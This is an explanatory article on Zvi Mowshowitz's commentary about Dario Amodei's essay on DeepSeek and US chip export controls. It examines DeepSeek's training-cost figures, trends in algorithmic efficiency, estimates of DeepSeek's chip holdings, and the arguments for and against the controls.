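# Zvi Mowshowitz on Dario Amodei's Essay About DeepSeek and Chip Export Controls

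## The essay and Mowshowitz's coverage of it

On 29 January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose cheap and capable models had set off a panic on the American stock market two days earlier. Amodei argued that the models were roughly what anyone following the fall in AI costs should have expected, and that they gave the United States more reason to keep its advanced chips out of China. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, responded on 31 January. He accepted most of Amodei's facts and supported the chip controls, but disagreed with him about their purpose. Amodei hoped the controls would give the United States and its allies a lead in AI that might become lasting. Mowshowitz condemned that hope as jingoism, and found it more alarming because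 it came from a company founded to make AI safe.

Before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei led the development of the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post on the essay. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers spend more on training them, and much of the essay depends on them. Mowshowitz is a commentator who publishes a very long weekly digest of AI news with his own verdicts, and writes separate posts on stories that need more space. He fears that AI far more capable than people will be, as he wrote in *AI #102*, "the thing that will get us all killed", and he judges the heads of AI companies largely by whether they are speeding up its development.

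### V3, R1 and the market panic

DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released a general language model called DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024. Developers build such a model mainly by pretraining it, which means having it predict the next word throughout an enormous collection of text and adjusting it after each error. Amodei considered V3 the company's real achievement, mostly a feat of efficient engineering, and wrote that it "should have made people take notice a month ago". Mowshowitz largely agreed. Few people outside the field did, although the paper released with V3 already contained the number behind the later uproar. Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, quotes the passage, which puts the cost of the official training run at $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and experiments.

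DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. In *AI #100* (2025), Mowshowitz called it "at least non-crazy" to claim that R1 was the most important event of that day. R1 is a reasoning model: it writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI had released the first public model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. Companies build reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as math or coding problems, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

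Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek's r1* describes how DeepSeek trained R1. The company first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for using labels to separate its reasoning from its answer, but did not grade the reasoning itself. R1-Zero could solve problems, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a small set of prepared examples, and later added training on other kinds of work, such as creative writing. Amodei found R1 less interesting than V3 as engineering because it added a second stage of training to V3.

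Both models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek let anyone download the numbers that training produced and that make up the finished model. Other companies could run R1 on their own machines, alter it, or sell access to it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was offering it to customers within days of the panic. Most of the public encountered R1 through DeepSeek's free app, released on 11 January. Downloads reached about 300,000 a day, as many as Anthropic's Claude app had received in the whole previous month, and the app then rose to first place in Apple's App Store. For a time, DeepSeek accepted new registrations only from Chinese mobile numbers.

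Mowshowitz thought the app succeeded because it was free, had no advertisements, ran a very good model and let users see the chain of thought. News coverage of the panic then brought in more users. Amodei also suspected that the visible reasoning explained much of the attention, since OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer. He called R1 the first model to show its reasoning to users, but Mowshowitz pointed out that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had done so weeks earlier, though hardly anyone had heard of it.

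On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, closed almost 17% lower, erasing more than $500 billion of market value. Apple, which was not trying to build the most powerful models, gained about 3% the same day. NBC DFW (2025) connected the turmoil with the DeepSeek app's rise to the top of the App Store. The timing would otherwise be odd, because R1 had been public for a week and the V3 paper for a month.

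Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling" in a footnote. Mowshowitz also thought the price had moved in the wrong direction, because developers who can get more out of each chip have more reason to buy chips. In *AI #102* he cited early evidence from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips from Amazon had risen in many regions since the release of V3 and R1. Rental prices are decent evidence about demand for computing but weaker evidence about Nvidia's share price, which also depends on how long the company can keep competitors away and where it may sell. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, Roon, suggested that traders might be expecting harsher limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, or fearing that a strong free model would cut off funding for some American labs. Mowshowitz conceded that investors might have overrated Nvidia's protection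 from competitors, but he did not accept that the industry had bought far more computing than it needed.

### The chips and the rules in January 2025

Amodei and Mowshowitz use "export controls" to mean US rules that ban the sale of advanced AI chips to China or require a license for it. The US government introduced the first round in October 2022 and tightened it in October 2023. Three chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation matter to the argument.

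| Chip | How it differs | Sale to China, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | The full-strength chip | Illegal since its release |
| H800 | An H100 with slower links to other chips, designed to fit under the 2022 limits | Legal until October 2023, then illegal |
| H20 | Far less calculating power than an H100, but large and fast memory | Legal |

The differences matter because training a model and running it require different things from a chip. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so performance depends on both computing power and the links between chips. Running a finished model depends mainly on moving data out of memory quickly each time the model produces a word. This is why Amodei describes the H20 as less efficient for training and more efficient for "sampling", the generation of answers. Reasoning models make sampling more important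 because they write so much before they answer.

DeepSeek's paper gives its training costs in hours of H800 time, and Mowshowitz believed that the company had trained V3 on H800s. The total number of chips it owned was known only from estimates, which were sometimes misreported. Amodei himself had said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. In the essay he corrected this, explaining that the reports concerned 50,000 Hopper chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The distinction matters because DeepSeek could buy H20s legally, while having H100s would suggest smuggling.

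That month, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a further regulation, on "AI diffusion", which was to extend licences and quotas for AI chips to most of the world from May. Amodei wanted the government to close the gap in the rules that still allowed H20 sales to China. By the time Mowshowitz replied, the new Trump administration was reportedly considering this, and Nvidia's shares had dropped about another 5% on the news.

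### What Amodei wrote

Amodei had called for stricter controls in an earlier article with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, and in this essay he asks whether DeepSeek's releases had undermined that case. The first of the essay's three parts describes three "dynamics" of AI development: models improve smoothly as developers spend more on training; new techniques keep lowering the cost of a given level of ability; and developers occasionally find a new kind of training to spend on, as they had just done with reinforcement learning. In the second part, Amodei applies these ideas to V3 and R1 and concludes that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the trend. The third part, which he calls his main topic, is the policy argument. He expects AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If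 China can get that many, both it and the United States will have such AI, which he calls a bipolar world; if it can't, the world will be at least temporarily unipolar, and only the United States and its allies will have the technology. He argues that well-enforced export controls determine which of these happens.

Amodei described DeepSeek's researchers as curious people who wanted to make useful technology, not as adversaries. He objected to the government they answer to. He took no position on the accusation, then spreading from OpenAI to Washington, that DeepSeek had trained its models on the output of American ones (known as distillation). For the purposes of the essay, he accepted the company's account of its training.

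### Mowshowitz's posts

Mowshowitz had been following DeepSeek before the panic. He devoted a post to V3 on 31 December 2024 and another to R1 in the week of its release. At the end of January the story grew so large that he took it out of his weekly digest altogether, explaining in *AI #101*, on 30 January, that DeepSeek and the policy responses would get their own post the next day. Four of his posts matter most here:

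- "DeepSeek Panic at the App Store" (28 January) explains the app's success and tries to calm readers about the training cost and about claims that China had taken the lead. It appeared the day before Amodei's essay and already contains the worry behind Mowshowitz's later criticism, that a jingoistic urge to beat China would push the US government into something reckless. He compared the mood to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles.
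- "DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday" (29 January) deals with the reactions of AI companies and investors. Mowshowitz argues there that more computing still buys better models, and notes that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both said since R1's release that they still expected very large and expensive training runs.
- "DeepSeek: Don't Panic" (31 January) contains his main response to the essay, in a section headed "Machines Not of Loving Grace". The heading turns round the title of "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei's 2024 essay on the good that powerful AI could do. Mowshowitz quotes long passages and comments as he goes, so that agreement on costs, support for the controls and dismay at the call for a race all stand within a few paragraphs of one another.
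- "AI #102: Made in America" (6 February) brings further estimates of DeepSeek's spending and chips, and returns to Amodei's rhetoric.

In "Don't Panic", Mowshowitz also took the essay as confirmation that Anthropic had unreleased reasoning models, because Amodei named Anthropic among the companies that had found reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. He inferred that a much better public model was coming soon. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model with a reasoning mode, on 24 February.

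Mowshowitz returned to Amodei in *AI #102* while responding to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. Critch had urged people not to condemn the heads of the leading AI companies wholesale, partly because they had been fairly open about the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz replied that they had spent the past 18 months walking those statements back, and complained that Amodei and Altman "write full jingoists editorials calling for nationwide races". He did not name *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and "editorials" also covers Altman's writing, but he almost certainly had the essay in mind, because he had made nearly the same charge against it six days earlier. He agreed with Critch that attacking every lab merely for existing was poor strategy.

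In the same issue, Mowshowitz linked to a new interview with Amodei that he had not yet listened to, on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked Amodei about R1, his message to Chinese engineers, and the tension between restricting chips and believing that AI will benefit people everywhere.

Mowshowitz returned to the subject a week later, without mentioning the essay. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, on 12 February, he quoted Amodei's statement on the international AI summit that had just ended in Paris. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to address the need for democracies to keep the lead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic upheaval. Mowshowitz remarked only that Amodei was repeating what he had said elsewhere, and thought "missed opportunity" far too mild. He directed most of his anger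 in that post at the American and French governments, which he accused of tearing down international cooperation on safety. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), he wrote that Amodei had "reiterated his stances on China, export controls, democracy, AI policy", and that the interview had played down the risk of catastrophe.

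## Was DeepSeek's low cost to be expected?

Amodei thought DeepSeek's low cost was to be expected. To support this, he calculated whether the difference in training cost between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, was larger than the months between the two models would explain.

### Amodei's calculation

The calculation uses what Amodei calls the scaling curve, which plots capability against spending on training. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. New techniques shift the curve, so a "compute multiplier" of 2x lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x and occasionally about 10x. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms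 alone were cutting the cost of a given capability by 1.68x a year. His guess for 2025, which seems to include better hardware too, was about 4x.

From there he reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. If costs fall 4x a year, a new model as good as Sonnet should cost 3 to 4 times less.
2. V3 is not as good as Sonnet. Amodei put the difference at about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that matching V3 should take only half the money that matching Sonnet takes. He called this "quite generous" to V3.
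3. Four times two is eight, so V3 could cost up to 8x less than Sonnet and still be on trend.

He would not give Sonnet's exact cost, only "a few $10M's". He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. V3 would be exactly on trend if Sonnet cost eight times that, or about $45 million, and ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more. So Amodei was in effect saying that Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million, which he was in a position to know and his readers weren't. The factor of 2x is a guess even for him. Without it, the break-even cost falls to about $22 million, and "a few $10M's" would probably put DeepSeek ahead of the trend.

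His first step is also slightly off. The 9 to 12 months are counted back from the date of the essay, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and Amodei describes the American models as 7 to 10 months older. At 4x a year, that gap makes a model 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper, not 3 to 4 times. The table below uses the middle of the range, 8.5 months, and shows how fast costs would have to fall each year to put V3 exactly on trend, for several possible costs of Sonnet.

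| If Sonnet cost | V3 was cheaper by | Yearly fall needed if V3 is 2x weaker | Yearly fall needed if V3 is as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6x | 2.3x | 6x |
| $30 million | 5.4x | 4x | 11x |
| $45 million | 8.1x | 7x | 19x |

At $30 million, Amodei's numbers are almost exactly consistent, but only if V3 is 2x weaker. He had some grounds for this, since Anthropic found Sonnet much better at real-world coding. The 2x gap is harder to defend for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he also named as a comparison. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) agreed in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, that V3 beat GPT-4o, but added that GPT-4o was by then an old model. Amodei conceded that a single scaling curve is a crude average over models with different strengths.

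He also considered V3's fall in cost less steep than the fall in price from the original GPT-4 to Sonnet, which came out 15 months later, outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and sold for about 10x less. But a tenfold fall in 15 months is about 6x a year, so V3's eightfold fall within a year is steeper, unless it is first halved because V3 is the weaker model. Prices also include a profit margin, which can shrink without training getting any cheaper.

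### How fast costs were falling

Amodei's estimate of 4x a year is near the low end of what researchers have since estimated. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a given capability at 3x to 60x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, so that models could be compared even if they had never taken the same tests. Its main method gives about 6x a year. In February 2026, Anson Ho raised his best guess to about 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. If 10x is right and Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was roughly on trend even if it was just as good as Sonnet, and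 Amodei did not need his 2x allowance for V3 being weaker. If the true figure is 2x, DeepSeek was ahead of the trend in every row of the table.

The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The highest, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tracks how little computing later models need to match a capability level that an earlier model has already reached. DeepSeek was catching up in this way. The lowest, about 1.6x a year, comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which held the training data and model size fixed. Much of the progress may come from changes in those two things. Ho thinks better data, including data written by stronger models, explains a large part of the measured gains. He cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from while using 3% of the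 computing. If DeepSeek learned from American models in this way, V3's low cost was still on trend for a follower, but the American labs had already paid for part of the work.

A past trend may also not apply to two models trained in the same year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 to two changes. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes bring larger gains as models grow, so the gains kept rising long after the discoveries. Anthropic and DeepSeek could both use these changes by 2024, so the changes cannot explain why one company's model was cheaper than the other's. The 88% figure is tentative because the experiments were small and the paper extrapolates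 them to models about 100,000 times larger.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, disputes Amodei's figure of 4x a year. Over seven years, that rate would mean a 16,000-fold improvement. The author finds this absurd, having counted perhaps a tenfold gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the transformer itself. The author suspects double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers may count the recovery as a 1.5x multiplier, although a given model costs as much to train as it did before the expansion. If Amodei's 4x includes gains like that, the real trend is slower and V3 is more impressive than he allowed. The post's other example,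 gains that come with a new generation of chips, doesn't undermine Amodei's argument, because those gains do lower the cost of training, which is what he was comparing.

The later estimates therefore leave Amodei's conclusion plausible but unproven. They support the weaker claim that DeepSeek did not need an unprecedented breakthrough to train V3 for $5.6 million.

### What the $5.6 million covers

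DeepSeek calculated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people suspected that the company was hiding the true number. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* (2025) checked the figure by estimating how much computation the training required. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token (a fragment of a word). Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, are therefore active at a time. Training with that many active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^24 calculations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could do this in the reported 55 days at only 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting, and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

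Mowshowitz also accepted the number, though he pointed out that DeepSeek had a strong motive to lie about it. He objected to what people did with it, which was to treat the price of one run as the cost of creating R1. The $5.5 million, as he usually rounded it, is what the computing for V3's training would have cost on the rental market. It leaves out:

- the cluster of chips, which DeepSeek had built for itself and tuned closely to its software;
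- the step from V3 to R1;
- the engineers, and all the work of finding out how to do this;
- the collection of the training data.

DeepSeek's total spending is disputed. Mowshowitz quoted SemiAnalysis's estimate of almost $1.3 billion for DeepSeek's servers and $715 million for operating them. The current text of that analysis, by Patel and colleagues, gives higher figures of about $1.6 billion and $944 million. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who follows DeepSeek closely, called the estimates disputed and thought the company might have spent less than $200 million in total. Mowshowitz replied that estimates can be wrong, but he had "a hard time seeing" how these could be wrong by that much, and SemiAnalysis had been reliable before. Part of the disagreement may be about what to count. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew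 out of, which also uses them for trading. Servers also last for years and serve customers as well as researchers, so their purchase price is not the cost of developing a model.

Company accounts published since then give a better idea of how much research computing usually goes to the training runs behind released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings from two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The share was about 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek was similar, a $5.6 million run implies roughly $25 million to $58 million of research computing, excluding salaries, which is far more than the headlines suggested but far less than a billion dollars.

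None of this affects the comparison with Sonnet, as long as "a few $10M's" is also the cost of a training run. Patel and colleagues read the figure that way, because Anthropic would not have had to raise billions from investors if it had needed only tens of millions.

The step from V3 to R1 cost very little. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. It inferred some 8,000 rounds of reinforcement learning from DeepSeek's papers, and assumed that each round used 1,024 questions, 64 attempts at each question and about 4,000 tokens per attempt. The number of questions was a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and half as many would have halved the estimate. Patel and colleagues were more suspicious. They noticed that the R1 paper did not mention the computing used, and called this "not an accident". In September 2025 DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000 in the journal *Nature*, as CTV News'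 *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate, and it covers only the extra training, not V3. DeepSeek's figure supports Amodei's statement that making R1 out of V3 was "probably very cheap".

### Would cheaper training reduce spending?

Investors had feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models cost so little to train, but Amodei expected them to buy more. He argued that companies want the most capable model they can get, so they put every saving into a better model, "limited only by the company's financial resources". Economists call the general idea the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. Stratechery noted that Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, had invoked it on the day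 of the market panic.

Mowshowitz wrote that Amodei's conclusion "makes sense" if a model improves by a fixed amount each time a developer spends ten times as much. That condition is too weak to support the conclusion. Let C be what a company spends on training, m the compute multiplier, and *a* a number for how much the company values improvement. Under Mowshowitz's condition, the value of the model is a·log(mC), and the company wants to make a·log(mC) − C as large as possible. Since log(mC) equals log(m) + log(C), the multiplier adds a·log(m) to the value however much the company spends. An extra dollar of spending adds a/C dollars of value, so the company should stop when C equals *a*. This amount doesn't depend on m, so if training becomes 4x more efficient, the model gets better but the company spends the same amount as before.

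Spending rises with efficiency only if value grows faster than a logarithm. For example, if value is proportional to the square root of mC, the best C is proportional to m, so a 4x multiplier leads to 4x the spending. Each tenfold increase in effective computing then multiplies the model's value by about three, whereas with a logarithm it only adds a fixed amount. Amodei may well believe that AI is like this. He suggests that a factor of ten could be the difference between the skill of an undergraduate and a PhD, and each such step might be worth much more than the last. But the reason he gives, that the value at the end of the curve is "so high", only makes *a* larger. That explains why companies spend a lot, but not why they would spend more when training gets cheaper.

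However, a company that cannot raise or spend as much as it would like will use its whole budget even if its techniques improve. Mowshowitz seems to have seen DeepSeek this way. He thought a training run costing $56 million or even $560 million would have been worth it for a better model built with the same techniques.

Spending has risen since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That fits Amodei's prediction, but the total includes the cost of serving customers, and it would also have risen if investors had become more willing to pay. Individual training runs have not always grown. GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI chose a smaller model and put its effort into the later stages of training, according to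 an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

### The verdicts, and what the essay left out

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about the use of AI, found Amodei's cost analysis compelling, and Mowshowitz was "largely inclined to agree". Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek's models were impressive, but that the American labs still led and could have matched V3's efficiency had they wanted to. He was surprised by Amodei's statement that Anthropic had not used any larger model in training Sonnet. He found the strategy odd, but did not think Amodei would lie about it.

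Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes on AI policy, reached much the same view in a list of ten points that Mowshowitz recommended. He likened using the $6 million figure to comparing the cost of treating one patient in China with the cost of building an entire hospital in the United States. Mowshowitz thought the ratio in this analogy was too large. Wildeford put DeepSeek six to eight months behind OpenAI and described its story as "expected progress within existing constraints".

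However, Mowshowitz did not think everything about DeepSeek was predictable. The day before the essay appeared, he had replied to policy analyst Dean Ball, who said that R1 should have surprised nobody. Mowshowitz agreed that someone was bound to copy OpenAI's reasoning model o1 eventually, but he did not think anyone should have expected a copy so soon or so good. Amodei's calculation does not address this, because it concerns V3, and a trend in training costs does not predict who will reproduce a new method or when.

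The essay is weaker on R1. Amodei overlooked Gemini Flash Thinking, which, according to Patel and colleagues, was cheaper than R1 and beat it on the three benchmarks Google had published.

The essay also never mentions R1-Zero, the experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. A commenter on a copy of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, found this strange and quoted the team behind the ARC Prize, a contest built around a reasoning benchmark: "R1-Zero is significantly more important than R1." Ben Thompson of Stratechery agreed. In training, R1-Zero made several attempts at each question, and DeepSeek's method favored those that scored better than the others. Its score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It also began to spend longer on hard problems and to reconsider its first approach, though nobody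 had shown it how.

The commenter wondered whether the big labs already knew all this or whether Amodei was playing it down. OpenAI knew at least some of it, since its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the time that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But DeepSeek published its method, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thought that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1. The omission doesn't affect the arithmetic about V3, but it makes it harder to accept Amodei's judgment that R1 was "much less interesting" as innovation.

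### The crossover point

Amodei said DeepSeek caught up with o1 so quickly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, every company was still spending very little on it, and raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Patel and colleagues also expected the gaps between companies to widen, and Wildeford thought DeepSeek might fall further behind.

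Ten months later it had not happened. When Ho and colleagues ranked models in November 2025, the top ten, which included reasoning models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another. The best models were gaining 0.55 points a year, so that gap amounts to four or five months of progress. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, so at least two companies were still very close at the top.

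Much smaller companies also stayed in business. Denain and Wu put research computing at $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a year, against $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. They suggest that followers can read papers, study finished models or train on their output instead of paying for many of the experiments that leaders have to run. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. The evidence that followers save on experiments is thin, since MiniMax's spending fits the idea and Z.ai's does not. Amodei's forecast may still hold for the very best models, which only a few companies can afford to build. It was wrong about good reasoning models in general, probably because the fast fall in costs he described in the same essay keeps bringing last year's best models within reach of companies with far less money.

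## Does DeepSeek strengthen the case for chip export controls?

Amodei thought it did. On his account, cheaper training only means that a developer with many chips can build something better with them, so it still matters whether China can get them. He called the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier. His argument has five steps:

1. AI that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek doesn't change this estimate, which already allowed for falling costs.
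2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China won't be able to make them. In a footnote Amodei repeats what he had written with Pottinger: the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei are much weaker than Nvidia's, and China may be unable to produce enough of them.
4. China won't be able to smuggle them in.
5. Well-enforced export controls are therefore the only thing that can keep China from having such AI.

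Amodei's argument about smuggling depends on scale. He wrote that "$1B of economic activity can be hidden", but that it is hard to hide $100 billion or even $10 billion. He valued the 50,000 Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly had at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and smugglers would also have to move them unnoticed.

Amodei's own cost trend limits how long the argument holds. If costs fall 4x a year, a model that takes 2 million chips to train in 2027 would take 500,000 in 2028, 125,000 in 2029, and 50,000 after about two years and eight months. China would need somewhat longer, because part of the 4x comes from better chips that it couldn't buy. So the controls can only delay China. Amodei claims little more than this, since he says only that the world would be "at least temporarily" unipolar.

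Whether DeepSeek's efficiency makes the controls more important depends on whether one worries about China winning a race with the United States or about China reaching some fixed level of AI. In a race where the United States has ten times as many chips, a technique both countries can use preserves that ratio and makes each chip more valuable, so the controls matter more. But every gain in efficiency also brings China closer to any fixed level with the chips it already has, so the controls matter less if that is the concern. Amodei and Mowshowitz mostly reason in terms of the race, while several of their critics reason in terms of a fixed level.

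### How many chips DeepSeek had

The figure of 50,000 chips came from SemiAnalysis. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls it the "best guess" of Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek acknowledged only 10,000 A100s, which are from the generation before Hopper. Amodei thought 50,000 chips probably put DeepSeek within a factor of two or three of the major American AI companies, and concluded that it was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than they were.

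The number may be far too high. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* records the view that the company had about 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s, all bought legally. Later evidence also points to a smaller fleet. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes of a mid-2026 investor meeting at which DeepSeek put its computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Most of that hardware had arrived in the previous two months, so DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 before then.

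Even though an H20 counts for only a fraction of an H100 in such a sum, the total is hard to reconcile with 50,000 Hopper chips. DeepSeek and Liang have not confirmed the minutes, and Liang had a reason to stress the shortage to investors. The total may also exclude chips belonging to High-Flyer, the hedge fund. Still, Amodei probably overestimated the computing power DeepSeek had.

### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

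Mowshowitz supported the controls and wrote that failing to enforce them would be "a major mistake". He thought every chip sold to China was one an American buyer could have used, and that selling chips would not slow China's efforts to make its own, because China was already trying as hard as it could. But he disagreed with Amodei about DeepSeek's position. He believed the company had spent so little on V3 because it couldn't get more chips, and cited Liang's statement that chips were the limiting factor.

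In a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang was asked about raising money and replied that money had never been the problem; "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of this gap to less efficient models and training, and half to less efficient use of data. In another interview, ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, the investor Kevin Xu said that even $100 billion would have bought DeepSeek only limited infrastructure, partly because of the controls. The host, Jordan Schneider, answered that China's local governments and large technology companies had plenty of chips. DeepSeek could therefore be short of chips even if China as a whole was not.

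Amodei had a reason to play down the chip shortage. Many people were saying that the export controls had backfired by forcing DeepSeek to innovate, and he replied that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations and that its engineers were very talented. But playing down the shortage makes it harder for him to argue that the controls were working, because if DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as its American rivals, the controls had not yet held it back much.

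Amodei cited DeepSeek's reported mix of H100s, H800s and H20s as evidence that the export controls worked. Without them, he argued, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. That is a fair inference about what DeepSeek could buy, but it is little evidence that the controls slowed its research. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the original rules allowed, so V3's success is almost no evidence for or against the stricter rules of October 2023.

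Amodei therefore has a good case that DeepSeek doesn't show the controls have failed, but a weaker one that it shows they are working. Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the controls, had argued before the essay appeared that R1 was no sign they were failing. Mowshowitz, like Amodei, called DeepSeek evidence that the controls worked. Liang's complaint gave him better grounds for this, though a founder may blame a shortage for more than it caused.

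### Objections

Teortaxes, the commentator who had disputed the estimates of DeepSeek's spending, wrote about the company rather than the essay. He told Mowshowitz that DeepSeek was so efficient that it probably already had enough chips to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). If so, he said, the "export controls have already failed". Mowshowitz thought this highly unlikely. Even if it were true, he added, the race would continue, because it would then depend on how fast each side's AI could help it produce more chips. In that case, he argued, the United States would have started the controls "not a moment too soon" and should tighten them.

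This reply makes sense if computing power still decides the outcome after both countries have AGI, for example by limiting how many copies each can run. But with it, Mowshowitz gives up Amodei's aim of keeping China from having such AI at all. It also means Mowshowitz would want tighter controls whether or not DeepSeek had enough chips, so nothing DeepSeek achieved could count against the controls.

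In the forum thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected that if such models appear in 2026 or 2027, China and several other countries will by default be able to steal them almost immediately. A country that steals a model doesn't need a cluster to train it. The answer in the thread is that China probably still wouldn't have enough chips to run the stolen models on a competitive scale. If so, the most important chips to withhold are those that are good at running models, such as the H20. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who disclosed a conflict of interest, proposed lifting the controls on chips for running models. Mowshowitz replied that developers can, to a fair degree, use computing power for either training or running models.

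In *AI Geopolitics debate!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also accepted that someone in the United States would soon have matched DeepSeek's savings, but he rejected most of the essay's other claims. He wrote that nobody knows whether AI at this level needs millions of chips. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, he argued, and with the right software a few hundred chips or even a few dozen might be enough. The brain shows that very efficient intelligence is possible, but not that anyone will learn to build it before someone succeeds with millions of chips. If Marcus is right about the software, export controls won't help for long, because no government can keep track of a few dozen chips.

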